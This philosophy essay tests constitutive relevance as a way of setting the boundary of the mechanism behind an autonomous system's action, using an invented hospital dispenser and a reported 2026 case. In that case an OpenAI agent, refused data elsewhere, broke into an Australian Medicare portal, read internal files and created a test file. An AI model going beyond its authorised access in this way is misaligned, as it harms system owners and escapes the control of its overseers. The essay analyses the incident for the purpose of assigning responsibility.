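# Constitutive relevance as a test of which people, software and procedures belong to the mechanism behind an autonomous system's action

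## Two meanings of "mechanism" and the boundary question

Constitutive relevance is a term from the philosophy of science for the relation between a working part and the phenomenon it helps to make up. When a roundworm backs away from a touch on the head, certain neurons and muscles are constitutively relevant to the retreat, while others that may be just as close are not. A group of philosophers known as the new mechanists developed the notion to explain how biologists tell the two apart.

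Meaningful human control belongs to a separate debate, which began with autonomous weapons. It is the kind of human control over an autonomous system that keeps people responsible for what the system does. On one theory, people have such control only if the mechanism that produced the system's action responds to human reasons. To apply this theory, we need to know which people, programs and procedures make up the mechanism, but the theory doesn't provide a test for this. Constitutive relevance looks like a candidate test, but moral philosophers and philosophers of science mean different things by "mechanism".

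### Guidance control

The moral sense of "mechanism" comes from the debate about free will. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza defend the view that people can be responsible for their actions even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Their central notion is guidance control, which a person has over an action when it comes from the person's own mechanism and that mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons. "Mechanism" here means the process that leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation or an urge that somebody else has planted in the agent's brain.

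Fischer and Ravizza speak more of mechanisms than of persons because of a thought experiment that Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. Black wants Jones to do a certain thing and stands ready to take over Jones's brain if Jones wavers. Jones does it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible for what he did. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that responsibility depends on the process that actually led to the action, which was Jones's own deliberation. Had Black stepped in, a different mechanism would have operated and Jones would not have been responsible.

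To test whether a mechanism responds to reasons, Fischer and Ravizza hold it fixed and vary the reasons. They imagine a situation in which the mechanism that produced the action still operates but the person has a sufficient reason to do something else. They then ask whether the person would recognise that reason and whether the person would act on it. One of the book's examples is Brown, who likes a non-addictive drug called Plezu that leaves him lounging on the sofa for hours. Suppose he would refuse it at a price of $1,000 but would see no reason to refuse it at $2,000. Then he doesn't understand why price counts, and the mechanism he acts on fails the test. Fischer and Ravizza require the reasons a person recognises to form an understandable pattern and to include moral reasons. They require much less for acting on reasons. If the mechanism would lead Brown to act on even one sufficient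 reason to abstain, they take this to show that it could have led him to act on any other.

The required responsiveness is "moderate" in this sense. A stronger condition, requiring the person to act on every sufficient reason, would excuse everyone who knows better and does the thing anyway. A weaker one, requiring a response to only a single reason of any sort, would count people as responsible even if their pattern of reasons makes no sense.

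The test depends on the mechanism staying the same while the reasons change. Alfred Mele presented Fischer and Ravizza with the case of Fred, whose fear of leaving home is so strong that he has not gone out in ten years and missed his daughter's wedding. Fred would have run outside if his house had been on fire. In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) accept the consequence that Fred is morally responsible for staying in, but add that he is not necessarily to blame. The fire bears on Fred's case only if the mechanism that would have driven him outside is the same one that kept him at home. If terror of fire sets off a different process, we can't infer anything about the phobia from the imagined fire, and Fred may not be responsible for staying in.

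The other condition, that the mechanism be the person's own, also has a test case. Scientists implant in Judith, who has always been peaceful, a strong but not irresistible urge to hit her friend. If the same mechanism were operating and resisting were the only way to save the earth from nuclear annihilation, she would resist, so the mechanism does respond to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza still deny that Judith is responsible for the blow. They hold that a mechanism becomes a person's own only when the person takes responsibility for it. People take responsibility by coming to see, from appropriate evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly react to them because of those choices. Judith has had no chance to do this with the implanted urge.

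When Michael Bratman asked Fischer and Ravizza how they tell the implanted mechanism from the ordinary one, they replied, "We do not have a well worked-out theory of mechanism individuation." They divide mechanisms in ways that seem intuitive and natural to them, try to be consistent, and ask readers to check whether they have been. Their book also presupposes that each act has one intuitively natural mechanism behind it to assess. Critics have complained that the theory relies on intuition exactly where it most needs a rule. It isn't obvious that brain science could supply one. Michael McKenna argued in a 2001 review that if fine neural detail defined a mechanism, one could not plausibly hold the mechanism fixed at all. A person who notices a new reason is already in a different neural state. The intuitive method works tolerably well for one person deliberating in the usual way, since few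 people would confuse deliberating with being steered by electrodes. It helps much less when several people and several programs contribute to one outcome, because hardly anyone has settled intuitions about what counts as a single mechanism there.

### Mechanisms in the philosophy of science

The new mechanists hold that scientists explain many phenomena by describing the organised parts and activities responsible for them. Their programme developed in the late twentieth century, largely through case studies from biology, and opposed the older view that to explain an event is to derive it from laws. Of the many definitions of a mechanism they have proposed, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal, widely accepted one: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of entities whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for it. "Responsible"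 has no moral meaning here, just as it has none when we say that certain neurons are responsible for a worm's retreat.

The other terms are easiest to explain with the worm, the running example in Craver, Glennan and Povich's *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*. The phenomenon is what the mechanism does, in this case the worm's backing away when something touches its head. Entities are the things that take part, such as touch-sensitive neurons and muscle cells. Activities are what the entities do. The touch neurons turn a mechanical push into an electrical signal, other neurons pass the signal on, and muscles contract. An interaction is two or more entities acting together, as when one neuron signals to the next. A component is an entity, with its activity, that belongs to the mechanism for a stated phenomenon. Many entities inside the worm are not components of this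 mechanism because they contribute nothing to the retreat.

These definitions have two consequences that matter for machines. First, a mechanism is always a mechanism for something, and an inert collection of parts is not one. Craver and colleagues compare such a collection to a stopped clock, whose parts we can pick out only because we first think of the clock as running. Second, the edge of a mechanism need not match the edge of any object. Some mechanisms run across several bodies, and some, such as the erosion of a riverbank, belong to no single body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a machine can be switched off, whereas a mechanism involves the machine in action and perhaps other things as well.

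The new mechanists also took a distinction from Wesley Salmon, who in 1984 separated two ways of explaining something by its place in the causal structure of the world. An etiological explanation cites earlier causes. A balloon expanded because someone heated it, and the worm has its nervous system because of how its species evolved and how the individual developed. A constitutive explanation describes what makes up the phenomenon. While the balloon expands, the molecules inside it move faster and strike its wall with greater force, and while the worm retreats, certain neurons fire and certain muscles contract. Salmon said little about constitutive explanation, which the new mechanists made their main task.

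Each kind of explanation needs its own standard of relevance. Only some of the events before the worm's retreat caused it, and only some of the activity inside the worm during the retreat was part of it. Craver and colleagues insist that being a part is different from being a cause, because a cause has to be distinct from its effect. When a neuron fires, its voltage rises and then falls. The rise is the first stage of the firing, so it does not cause the firing. This relation of part to whole is called constitutive relevance when the part contributes to what the whole does.

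In Fischer and Ravizza's theory of guidance control, a mechanism is a kind of process that leads to an action, and the pressing question is whether the same kind would still operate if the reasons were different. New mechanists would not count a reason or an inference as a mechanism, though they would agree that brains contain mechanisms that carry out reasoning. They start with one phenomenon and ask what it consists of, so their list of components does not by itself determine when two mechanisms are the same. The list does give Fischer and Ravizza's test something definite to hold fixed while the reasons vary, namely these components organised in this way.

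Such a list would leave out some of what Fischer and Ravizza want to say. Judith's reasoning may well use the same sorts of parts as anyone else's. In their view, she differs in how she got the urge and whether she has since made it her own, and how she got it is a matter of earlier causes.

### People and machines as one mechanism

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, brought guidance control into the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners and some governments had been demanding "meaningful human control" over these weapons, partly for fear of a responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and no human is fairly answerable for it, but few could say what the phrase required of an engineer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took Fischer and Ravizza's theory as a promising starting point without committing themselves to it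 as a theory of responsibility. That caution was sensible, since others dispute the theory as an account of human responsibility. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, for instance, argue that an agent could satisfy its conditions and intuitively still not be responsible.

By "mechanism", Fischer and Ravizza mostly meant processes within one person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on the view in philosophy of mind that human thinking extends into tools and surroundings, and they propose to treat autonomous systems as "part of the decision-making mechanisms" through which people act. Each of Fischer and Ravizza's conditions then applies to the larger arrangement of people and systems.

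The account of meaningful human control recasts responsiveness to reasons as tracking, a term from Robert Nozick. Nozick held that a person knows something only if she would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. A classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background fails this standard, however many photographs it has labelled correctly, because it would label a husky in the snow a wolf. Meaningful human control requires the system to track both the relevant facts and the relevant moral reasons of human beings, so that it would act differently if those reasons were different. The reasons need not be good ones. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war to carry out an unlawful attack, then on this account the weapon tracks her reasons, and she is culpable.

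The ownership condition becomes a tracing condition, which requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may legitimately hold that person to account for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody meets this condition. The programmers know a weapon's limits well but assume that the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. The result is a responsibility gap, even though no one meant any harm.

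They include a lot in the mechanism, and not always the same things. When they introduce tracking, the combined behaviour of the human operators, the technical system and its interfaces has to vary with human reasons. A page later they imagine a military agent who uses a mechanism to find out whether children are present at a target. This mechanism "mediates between her and the world", which puts her outside it, as someone looking through binoculars is outside the binoculars. Later still, they count a suitable system of social and legal rules as a necessary component of any socio-technical system (an arrangement of people, institutions and technology) that prevents responsibility gaps.

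One of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples is a cockpit fuel gauge that always shows ten per cent more fuel than is in the tank. They remark in a footnote that the gauge tracks the fuel level for a crew who know about the error, but not for a new crew who have not been told. If the mechanism under assessment were the gauge alone, the verdict would be the same for both crews, so it must somehow depend on what the crew know. The footnote leaves open whether the crew are parts of the mechanism or the people for whom it works.

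They do take up a related question, whose reasons a system ought to track, and they want it settled case by case. This differs from the question of who is in the mechanism, though the two are easily confused. An automated car should arguably track the reasons of the public authorities that make the traffic rules, but those authorities take no part when the car brakes at a junction.

Tracing also raises the difficulty, because it reaches back in time. A pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system also relies on the engineers, inspectors and mechanics who built and maintained it, and if the pilot is not at fault, responsibility may lead back to one of them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven speak of people in the "etiology" of the system, the same word Salmon used for earlier causes. Tracing may rightly lead to a designer who finished work years ago, but that does not make the designer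 part of the mechanism that operated when the system acted.

None of this amounts to a rule for membership, and the authors may not have needed one for design guidelines. They cite no new mechanist on the matter. Their references do include William Bechtel, a leading figure in that movement, but for a 1985 article on attributing responsibility to computer systems. Craver and colleagues write about worms, synapses and riverbanks. Using constitutive relevance to draw the boundary of a system under human control therefore goes beyond what either group of philosophers claimed for it, and needs its own justification.

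### A medicine dispenser

In an invented example, a hospital ward has a dispenser, a locked cabinet that releases medicines automatically. When a doctor enters an order for a patient, the dispenser releases the dose unless something stops the order. Two programs check each order first, and either can flag it as dangerous. One is a learned model, which engineers trained on past orders to pick out dangerous ones. The other is a rule checker, which compares the order with a fixed list of limits, such as maximum doses. Under a standing hospital rule, flagged orders go to a pharmacist, who can withhold them. If she does not withhold an order, the dispenser releases the dose as usual. Every flag also leaves an entry in an alert log.

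Suppose that the learned model flags an order because the dose is unusually high. The pharmacist sees the flag and lets the order through, the cabinet releases the medicine, and it harms the patient. We can test whether the mechanism behind the release responds to human reasons by asking what would have happened if the reasons had been different. Suppose a nurse had phoned the pharmacist to say that the patient was allergic to the drug, a fact that appears nowhere in the order. If the pharmacist belongs to the mechanism, it would have responded, because she would have withheld the medicine. If the mechanism consists only of the two programs and the cabinet, it would not have responded, because a phone call reaches neither program. The hospital is the same in both cases, so the answer depends on where we draw the mechanism's boundary.

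Mechanisms often extend beyond a casing, so drawing the boundary around the cabinet may leave out parts of the mechanism, even though it would fit the way people talk about what "the machine" did. Including everything that made a causal difference to the release would take in too much. The firm that built the cabinet, the power station and the teachers who trained the pharmacist would all count, and nobody could carry out a test that held all of them fixed. The pharmacist's job description is no better guide to the boundary, since it lists what she is supposed to do and would be the same on a night when she was away from her desk.

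The new mechanists hold that a part belongs to a mechanism if it is relevant to the phenomenon, and they have proposed experiments for testing relevance. For the dispenser, that means first specifying which release is in question, then asking whether the pharmacist, the learned model and the standing rule each played a part in carrying out that release or only helped to cause it from outside. Whether being in the mechanism makes the pharmacist responsible for the harm is a separate question. Judith's reasoning was certainly part of what made her hit her friend, but Fischer and Ravizza do not hold her responsible for the blow.

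## Stating the action to be explained

Before testing whether the pharmacist belongs to the mechanism, we have to say what the mechanism does. The new mechanists apply this requirement to all mechanisms. "There is no mechanism of the worm," Craver and colleagues write, nor of its nervous system. The worm has one mechanism for backing away from a touch and others for feeding and laying eggs, and a neuron may belong to one of these but not the others. This principle is called "Glennan's law", after the philosopher Stuart Glennan. Under this law, as Kaiser and Krickel (2016) explain in *The Metaphysics of Constitutive Mechanistic Phenomena*, how we describe the phenomenon determines which entities and activities belong to the mechanism.

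A body does many things, and all of its characteristic behaviour bears on what its parts are. Kaiser points out in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms* that a mechanism is for only one behaviour, so it usually includes far fewer things than the body does. It can also include things outside the body. For example, the mechanism by which a gecko sticks to a surface includes part of the gecko's surroundings.

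The hospital's dispenser also does several things. It releases doses, and we can suppose that it counts its stock and warns the ward when a drug runs low. We therefore can't answer "Is the pharmacist part of the dispenser?" without saying which of these actions we want to explain. She may well belong to the mechanism that releases flagged orders, but almost certainly not to the one that counts the stock.

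### A process between two points

Craver's 2007 diagram of a mechanism showed an acting thing as a circle, with its working parts below. In 2021, Craver and colleagues replaced it with a process running from a starting condition, ψin, to an end condition, ψout. They write ψ for the phenomenon itself. For the worm, ψin is the tap on the head and ψout is the backward movement. Various entities act in the series of events between the two, and the components are whatever lies on a causal path from ψin to ψout.

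Craver and colleagues changed the drawing partly because the circle suggested that a mechanism must be one well-bounded object. They warn that the new drawing can also mislead, because a process may branch and rejoin or contain backups, and the same component may appear at several stages, as the heart does in the circulation of the blood. When a process loops back on itself, they unroll the loop in time, so the second pass counts as a later stage.

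Both end points lie outside the mechanism. The tap sets off the worm's retreat but is not part of the mechanism. So once we include something in the start condition, we can no longer ask whether it is a component. If the process starts when a doctor decides to prescribe a drug, the decision is the trigger. To ask whether the decision belongs to the mechanism, we have to start the process earlier, for instance when the patient's test results reach the doctor.

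The statement also has to describe a process, not only a result. Kaiser and Krickel use the example of a cell that makes a protein. We can explain why the cell now contains the protein by listing earlier causes, or explain what happens while the cell makes it by describing the parts of the cell at work. Kaiser and Krickel argue that these explanations are of two different phenomena. Similarly, "Why did the patient get this drug?" is a question about a result, whose earlier causes go back without limit, while "How did the order become a released dose?" is about a process with a beginning and an end.

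Kaiser and Krickel hold that a phenomenon always consists of an object together with what that object is involved in, and is not only a relation between an input and an output. Craver and colleagues treat the object as optional, because of cases like the eroding riverbank. The optional version is more convenient for a hospital, because naming "the dispenser" or "the ward" as the acting object already assumes where the mechanism's boundary runs, which the test is supposed to determine.

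### One release, three starting points

One example is the order for an unusually high dose, which the learned model flagged and the pharmacist let through. Here, every version of the process ends when the dose leaves the cabinet, but there are at least three sensible places to start it.

| Start condition | Candidates for membership | Earlier causes |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor decides on the dose | The doctor typing in the order, the computer terminal, the queue of orders, both programs, the pharmacist, the cabinet | The doctor's reasoning up to the decision |
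| The order enters the queue | The queue, both programs, the pharmacist, the cabinet | Everything the doctor did, and the terminal |
| The flag appears on the pharmacist's screen | The pharmacist, the cabinet | Everything the doctor did, the terminal, the queue, both programs |

The middle column lists only candidate components. For example, the rule checker examined the order and did not flag it. The tests determine whether that makes it a component.

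Each description suits a different investigator. A researcher who studies prescribing errors would start with the doctor, an engineer who wants to know why dangerous orders get through would start with the queue, and a ward manager who wonders how pharmacists handle flags would start with the flag. The manager's version leaves out the learned model, even though the model raised the flag. In that version the flag is the starting point, like the tap on the worm's head, and whatever produced it is an earlier cause.

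The choice also changes the verdict on control, even though the people on the ward do exactly the same things in either case. Suppose a doctor has settled on a drug but the order is not yet in the queue, and the doctor drops the plan when a nurse mentions the patient's allergy. If the process began with the decision, the mechanism was already running and it responded to a reason. If the process begins with the queue or the flag, the mechanism never ran, so the nurse's warning is no evidence of how it responds.

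Experiments can't settle which description is right, because the experimenter has to specify a start condition and an end condition first. In one kind of experiment that Craver and colleagues describe, the experimenter brings about the start condition and checks whether the part in question becomes active. An experimenter who puts a high-dose order in the queue will see the learned model process it. If the experimenter instead puts a flag on the screen by hand, the model will be inactive while the pharmacist reads the flag and the cabinet releases the dose. Neither result is evidence against the other, because they concern different processes.

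The end condition is also a choice. If the process ends when the patient swallows the tablet, the nurse who carries it to the bedside becomes a candidate component of the mechanism.

### The Medicare portal

A real case shows how much can depend on how the action is stated. In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to the US company OpenAI opened non-public files on an Australian government website. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives the fullest chronology so far, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament on 23 November.

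The agent was an internal OpenAI model without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, and its task was to research spending on medicines. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal with aggregate figures on the public health system. It got into the portal between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian eastern time. Some reports give the date as 18 June, which it still was in the United States. OpenAI later wrote that the model had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public query page, without an account or a password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records.

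Reports differ on the type of run. In ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, an OpenAI spokesperson refers to an internal evaluation, while CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that the breach happened during training.

If the action to be explained is the access, the process starts when the agent receives its research task and ends when the portal returns the non-public files. The candidate components are the model, the software through which it sent requests to the web, the institute's website that refused them, and the portal's query page and server. Published accounts describe no OpenAI employee taking part in this process. The engineers who trained the model and the officials who kept an ageing portal online are earlier causes.

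Even this can start in more than one place. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said in September that the agent had chosen to "scale the fence" after the portal refused it certain information. A process that starts at the portal's refusal leaves out the attempt on the institute, which Marles then considered an entirely normal use of public information.

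The company's response is separate from the action to be explained. By 12 August OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, which it found while reviewing billions of past evaluation and training runs. At 2.42 am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for public tip-offs. ITPro reports that the company explained the gap by saying it had been "validating and investigating the facts". The agency's security staff found the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily sweep of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. According to Information Age, the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials heard of it nine days after the email.

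If this process runs from OpenAI's discovery to the moment the prime minister's office learned of the breach, the candidates are OpenAI's reviewers, whoever decided to use that address, the inbox and the staff who checked it. The agent is not a candidate because it had finished with the portal nearly eight weeks before the process began. Its break-in is an earlier cause of everything that followed. If the process instead ran to the end of September, it would include OpenAI's apology and its plan for an Australian task force, reported in The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026), and the executives behind them would also be candidates.

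People called both processes "the incident". The government called the incident unacceptable and the company's disclosure inadequate, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). Each judgement concerns a different process and needs separate evidence. For example, a company could report a break-in within the hour and still have been reckless in letting it happen.

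A later change at OpenAI may connect the two. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in October that OpenAI now watches its models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if one of them uses the internet in an unexpected way. If a person who can halt the run answers the alarm in a future case, that person will stand between the agent's task and the opened files, and will be a candidate for being part of the mechanism behind the access itself.

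### Whether the boundaries are real

Since the list of parts changes with the description, we may suspect that a mechanism's boundary depends only on how we look at it. Some philosophers of science have come close to saying so. Kaiser quotes Lindley Darden, who calls the identification of mechanisms "perspectival", and William Wimsatt, who argued that different theories can divide one complex system into parts whose boundaries don't coincide. Wimsatt still calls himself a realist, though about a "messy world".

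Bechtel went further in 2015, as Kaiser reports. He started from work on the nervous system suggesting that many processes in living things have no characteristic time span. If activity occurs at every time scale, nothing in nature marks where one mechanism stops and the next begins. Bechtel concluded that mechanisms as bounded things don't exist. In his view, scientists impose the boundaries and the time scale as an idealisation that helps them explain.

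Kaiser objects that if it is indeterminate which entities and activities belong to which mechanism, then mechanisms do not exist, and the world contains only entities and activities. She finds this implausible. Bechtel could avoid this conclusion by saying that talk of mechanisms concerns only how we explain things, but he would then give up nearly all of his account's claims about what the world contains.

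She also sets out a middle position, which she attributes to Glennan and, more tentatively, to Craver. Scientists choose which phenomenon to study according to their interests, and their choice may change over time. Once they have specified the phenomenon sufficiently, however, the boundary of its mechanism is fixed regardless of their interests. The position concerns particular events, such as the release of one dose on one night. Craver and colleagues likewise offer their analysis for particular cases and leave extending it to types for further work. Kaiser remarks that realism about biological kinds is heavily contested, so interests may have more influence on whether two events share a kind of mechanism. We return to this question when we discuss control.

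The middle position fits the dispenser case well. If we agree to start with the order in the queue, whether the order then passed through the learned model depends on how the system works, not on the interests of the hospital's lawyers.

Much depends on what counts as "sufficiently specified", though. An order enters a queue at a definite time, but a doctor's decision may form gradually over a ward round. If we can't say when the decision was complete, we can't say whether a remark that a colleague made halfway through belongs to the process or came before it, and the list of components will be as vague as the start condition.

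Bechtel's worry about time scales also arises on the ward. Suppose that months of false alarms have made the pharmacist quick to dismiss flags. Her response tonight continues a process that began long ago, and starting with tonight's flag cuts that process partway through. A defender of the middle position can accept this, because the cut concerns which phenomenon we choose to explain, and the defender never claimed that nature makes that choice. Refuting the position would require showing that the list is still open after the cut. The pharmacist's habit doesn't show this, because it affects how she responds to the flag without making it doubtful that she is the one responding.

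Two amendments seem necessary. The first is that a description of the phenomenon doesn't settle how finely to list the mechanism's parts. The pharmacist is a candidate, but so are the neurons that fire as she reads the screen, since each component has components of its own. A list of people and a list of neurons don't conflict, because the neurons are parts of the people, but somebody has to choose between them. An inquiry into responsibility needs the list of people, programs and procedures. So the level of detail, like the choice of phenomenon, depends on the inquirer's interests.

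The other amendment is that the description of the action comes first but may have to be revised in light of what the inquiry finds. Kaiser cites Bechtel and Robert Richardson's observation that findings about a mechanism can force researchers to "reconstitute the phenomenon", that is, to describe afresh what they set out to explain. In the Medicare case, anyone who started in September from the portal's refusal had reason to reconsider in December, because according to the new chronology the agent had sought non-public data elsewhere before it turned to the portal.

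### Who gets to choose the description

If people's interests determine which phenomenon is to be explained, an inquiry into responsibility has to decide whose interests count. The theory of meaningful human control gives some guidance, because it concerns the action of an autonomous system and whether human reasons could have changed it. That suggests starting when the system takes up the matter it acts on and ending when it completes the act that people complain about. For the dispenser, the process would run from the order entering the queue to the dose leaving the cabinet, and for the agent, from the research task to the opened files. Starting at the flag would omit the first part of the dispenser's own action, and starting with the doctor's decision would include events before the dispenser had anything to do.

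A critic can reply that this only hides the problem, because the choice of start condition determines who can come under suspicion. If a hospital starts its inquiry at the flag, the inquiry covers only the pharmacist and the cabinet, and the pharmacist will be the only person it finds who could have stopped the release. Descriptions of the Medicare breach can unintentionally have the same effect. The prime minister's office announced the results of its review by saying that "a rogue AI agent" had "infiltrated government websites", as Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes it. OpenAI's spokesperson said that "our models took actions we did not intend". Both statements may be accurate, but neither describes a person doing anything. If we need to know who was responsible before we can describe the event, a test that depends on the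 description can't tell us who was responsible.

Part of the objection rests on a mistake about what the list is for. Being on the list doesn't settle who is to blame, and tracing can still reach a doctor or an engineer who is off it. The objection is also too strong, because choosing which stretch of events to explain doesn't settle which parts belong to the mechanism. Suppose the hospital starts its description at the flag in order to blame the pharmacist for the release, but the button for withholding orders had been broken all week. Nothing she did at the screen could have stopped the dose, so the test would count in her favour even though the hospital chose the description with her in mind.

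The remaining worry is that inquirers could manipulate the start and end conditions. The best reply is for them to state these conditions publicly before they test any part, so that nobody can move the start after seeing who is inside the mechanism. They can also describe events without assigning fault, for example by starting the process when "an order enters the queue" rather than when "the pharmacist overlooks a warning". If findings force a new description, the inquirers can publish the change with their reasons and run the tests again.

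Anyone who thinks the description unfair can propose another, and the inquirers can test both. In the dispenser case, this would narrow the dispute considerably. The pharmacist is a candidate under all three descriptions, so she can't object that she is one only because of where the description starts. The doctor and the learned model are candidates under only some of the descriptions, so people need to argue about which description is right only for those two.

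The Australian government did something similar. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released the *Terms of Reference* on 24 September 2026, setting the scope of a "rapid review" almost seven weeks before the government published the recommendations. The department was to assess whether existing laws, governance and information-sharing were fit to prepare for and respond to a cyber incident involving AI, and to make recommendations on matters including the duty of AI firms to notify the authorities. The breach appears in the document only as the occasion for the review. Readers in September could see that the reviewers would look mainly at preparedness and response, and that their conclusions would be a poor guide to what produced the access.

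Other bodies could have investigated the access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also announced a forensic investigation with the help of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency. The federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of news coverage.

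The review also shows the limits of the procedure. A public scope stops people from moving the boundary later, but people with a stake can still draw it. The department carried out the review with Services Australia, whose inbox was on the path being examined. The government accepted and published all 18 recommendations, but Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that it withheld the findings. Readers can therefore compare the review's question with its recommendations, but not with the evidence behind them.

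Albanese had said that OpenAI took "way too long" to report the breach, and the scope accordingly included the notification duties of AI firms. Suspecting a particular party is a normal reason to ask a question, and it does no harm if the answer can still implicate someone else. The documents that came out in November show that OpenAI sent its email about four weeks after recording the breach. They also show that the email sat unread in a government inbox for a day and a half, and that another week passed before the prime minister's office heard of it.

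## The tests for whether a part belongs

Once we have said where a process starts and ends, we can ask which candidates take part in it. Biologists usually answer this kind of question by intervening. They silence a nerve cell and watch what the animal does, or they give the animal a task and record from the cell. In 2007 Carl Craver turned this practice into a general test, mutual manipulability. Several philosophers objected that nobody could carry out the half of the test that requires acting on the whole. In 2021 Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich replaced it with matched interlevel experiments, which do not require this.

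### Mutual manipulability

Under Craver's test, a candidate is a component if it meets three conditions. It has to be a part of the thing whose behaviour we want to explain. Some change to the part's activity has to change the behaviour of the whole (a bottom-up manipulation), and some change to the behaviour of the whole has to change the part's activity (a top-down manipulation).

Craver writes φ for the part's activity and ψ for the behaviour of the whole. If a researcher sets φ to φ₁, ψ must take a value that depends on it, f(φ₁). If she sets ψ to ψ₁, φ must take a value g(ψ₁). The functions f and g allow for activities that come in degrees, such as a neuron's rate of firing. For the bottom-up half of the test on the worm, the researcher might destroy a touch neuron and find that the worm no longer backs away from a tap. For the top-down half, she would tap the head and record from the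 neuron while the worm retreats.

The top-down half excludes things that merely have to be in place. Krickel, in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, recalls Craver's example of people completing word stems, a memory task in which they see the first few letters of a word and supply the rest. Stopping their hearts would change their performance, but we can't change the heartbeat by changing how they complete the words. The bottom-up half excludes by-products. The task may make someone frown while searching for a word, but holding the face still presumably wouldn't change the answer.

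Craver also gave a separate condition for showing that a part is irrelevant, which is that neither manipulation works. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, quote this passage and take it to mean that any part which fails mutual manipulability is irrelevant. On that reading, mutual manipulability is both necessary and sufficient for being a component. Craver and colleagues answer that this reading confuses "not both manipulations work" with "neither works". If only one works, whether the part is relevant stays open.

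In Craver's own example, the heart passes the bottom-up half of the test but fails the top-down half, so by his stated conditions the test neither establishes that the heart is a component nor excludes it. Many of the things we want to classify in a hospital are in the same position, because a process may depend on them without changing them.

### Ideal interventions

Craver took his idea of manipulation from James Woodward, whose 2003 theory explains causation in terms of what would happen if someone intervened. Roughly, one thing causes another if we could change the second by changing the first. This is plausible only if the intervention doesn't also affect the second thing by some other route, so Woodward defined an ideal intervention that rules this out.

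Suppose we want to know whether a warning light makes nurses respond faster, and we have a switch for turning it on. Using the switch is an ideal intervention on the light, with respect to the nurses' speed, if it meets four conditions. The switch has to turn the light on. While we use it, nothing else may control the light. The switch must affect the nurses only through the light, so a switch that also sounds a buzzer fails this condition. Our use of the switch must not coincide with anything else that affects their speed, as it would if we always pressed it just after a fresh shift had arrived. If the nurses respond faster when we use a switch like this, the light is a cause of their speed.

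An intervention that reaches the effect by more than one route, like the switch with the buzzer, is called "fat-handed". We can't tell from such an intervention what effect the light had.

It also follows from the definition that whether an intervention is ideal depends on which two things we are asking about, and this causes the trouble for Craver. The switch with the buzzer is a good way to find out whether pressing that switch speeds the nurses up, but a bad way to find out whether the light does.

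### The impossibility objection

Bottom-up manipulations fit Woodward's definition fairly well, since a researcher can often silence one neuron without otherwise interfering with the worm's movement. Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that top-down manipulations can't fit it at all. Their example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Cells in the leaf joints release potassium ions, the pressure inside the cells drops, and the tissue collapses. Under Craver's test, showing that the potassium release is a component of the folding requires an ideal intervention on the folding with respect to the release. They argue that touching the plant, the obvious candidate, can't be one.

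1. The folding can't change unless at least one of the events that make it up changes too. Philosophers say that the folding supervenes on those events.
2. So anything that changes the folding also changes some part, say the release of potassium.
3. There are three ways in which a touch could change both. It could change the folding, which then changes the release. It could change the release, which then changes the folding. Or it could change each of them separately.
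4. The first two require a whole to cause its own part or a part to cause the whole that includes it. Most new mechanists reject this, because a cause has to be distinct from its effect.
5. That leaves the touch as a separate cause of both. But an ideal intervention on the folding may reach the release only by way of the folding, so the touch is not an ideal intervention.

The same difficulty arises with any other way of making the mimosa's leaves fold, and with any other mechanism. A researcher might change the folding through some other part without affecting the potassium, but that would provide no evidence that the potassium matters.

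If mutual manipulability is necessary for being a component, as Baumgartner and Gebharter read Craver, then no mechanism has any components. On Craver's own reading the result is less absurd, but it still ruins the test, because no part could pass the top-down half. The test could show that some parts are irrelevant but never that any part is relevant.

Others have raised the same difficulty. Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, argued that top-down interventions probably break Woodward's rules whether the whole supervenes on its parts or is realised by them. Romero (2015), in *Why There Isn't Inter-Level Causation in Mechanisms*, argued that three claims only appear to conflict: Woodward's theory of causation, Craver's test, and the view that causation between a whole and its parts makes no sense. Craver and colleagues concede that the problem arises even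 without supervenience, as long as a part overlaps with the whole. They quote David Lewis's remark that speaking a whole sentence doesn't cause the speaking of its first half.

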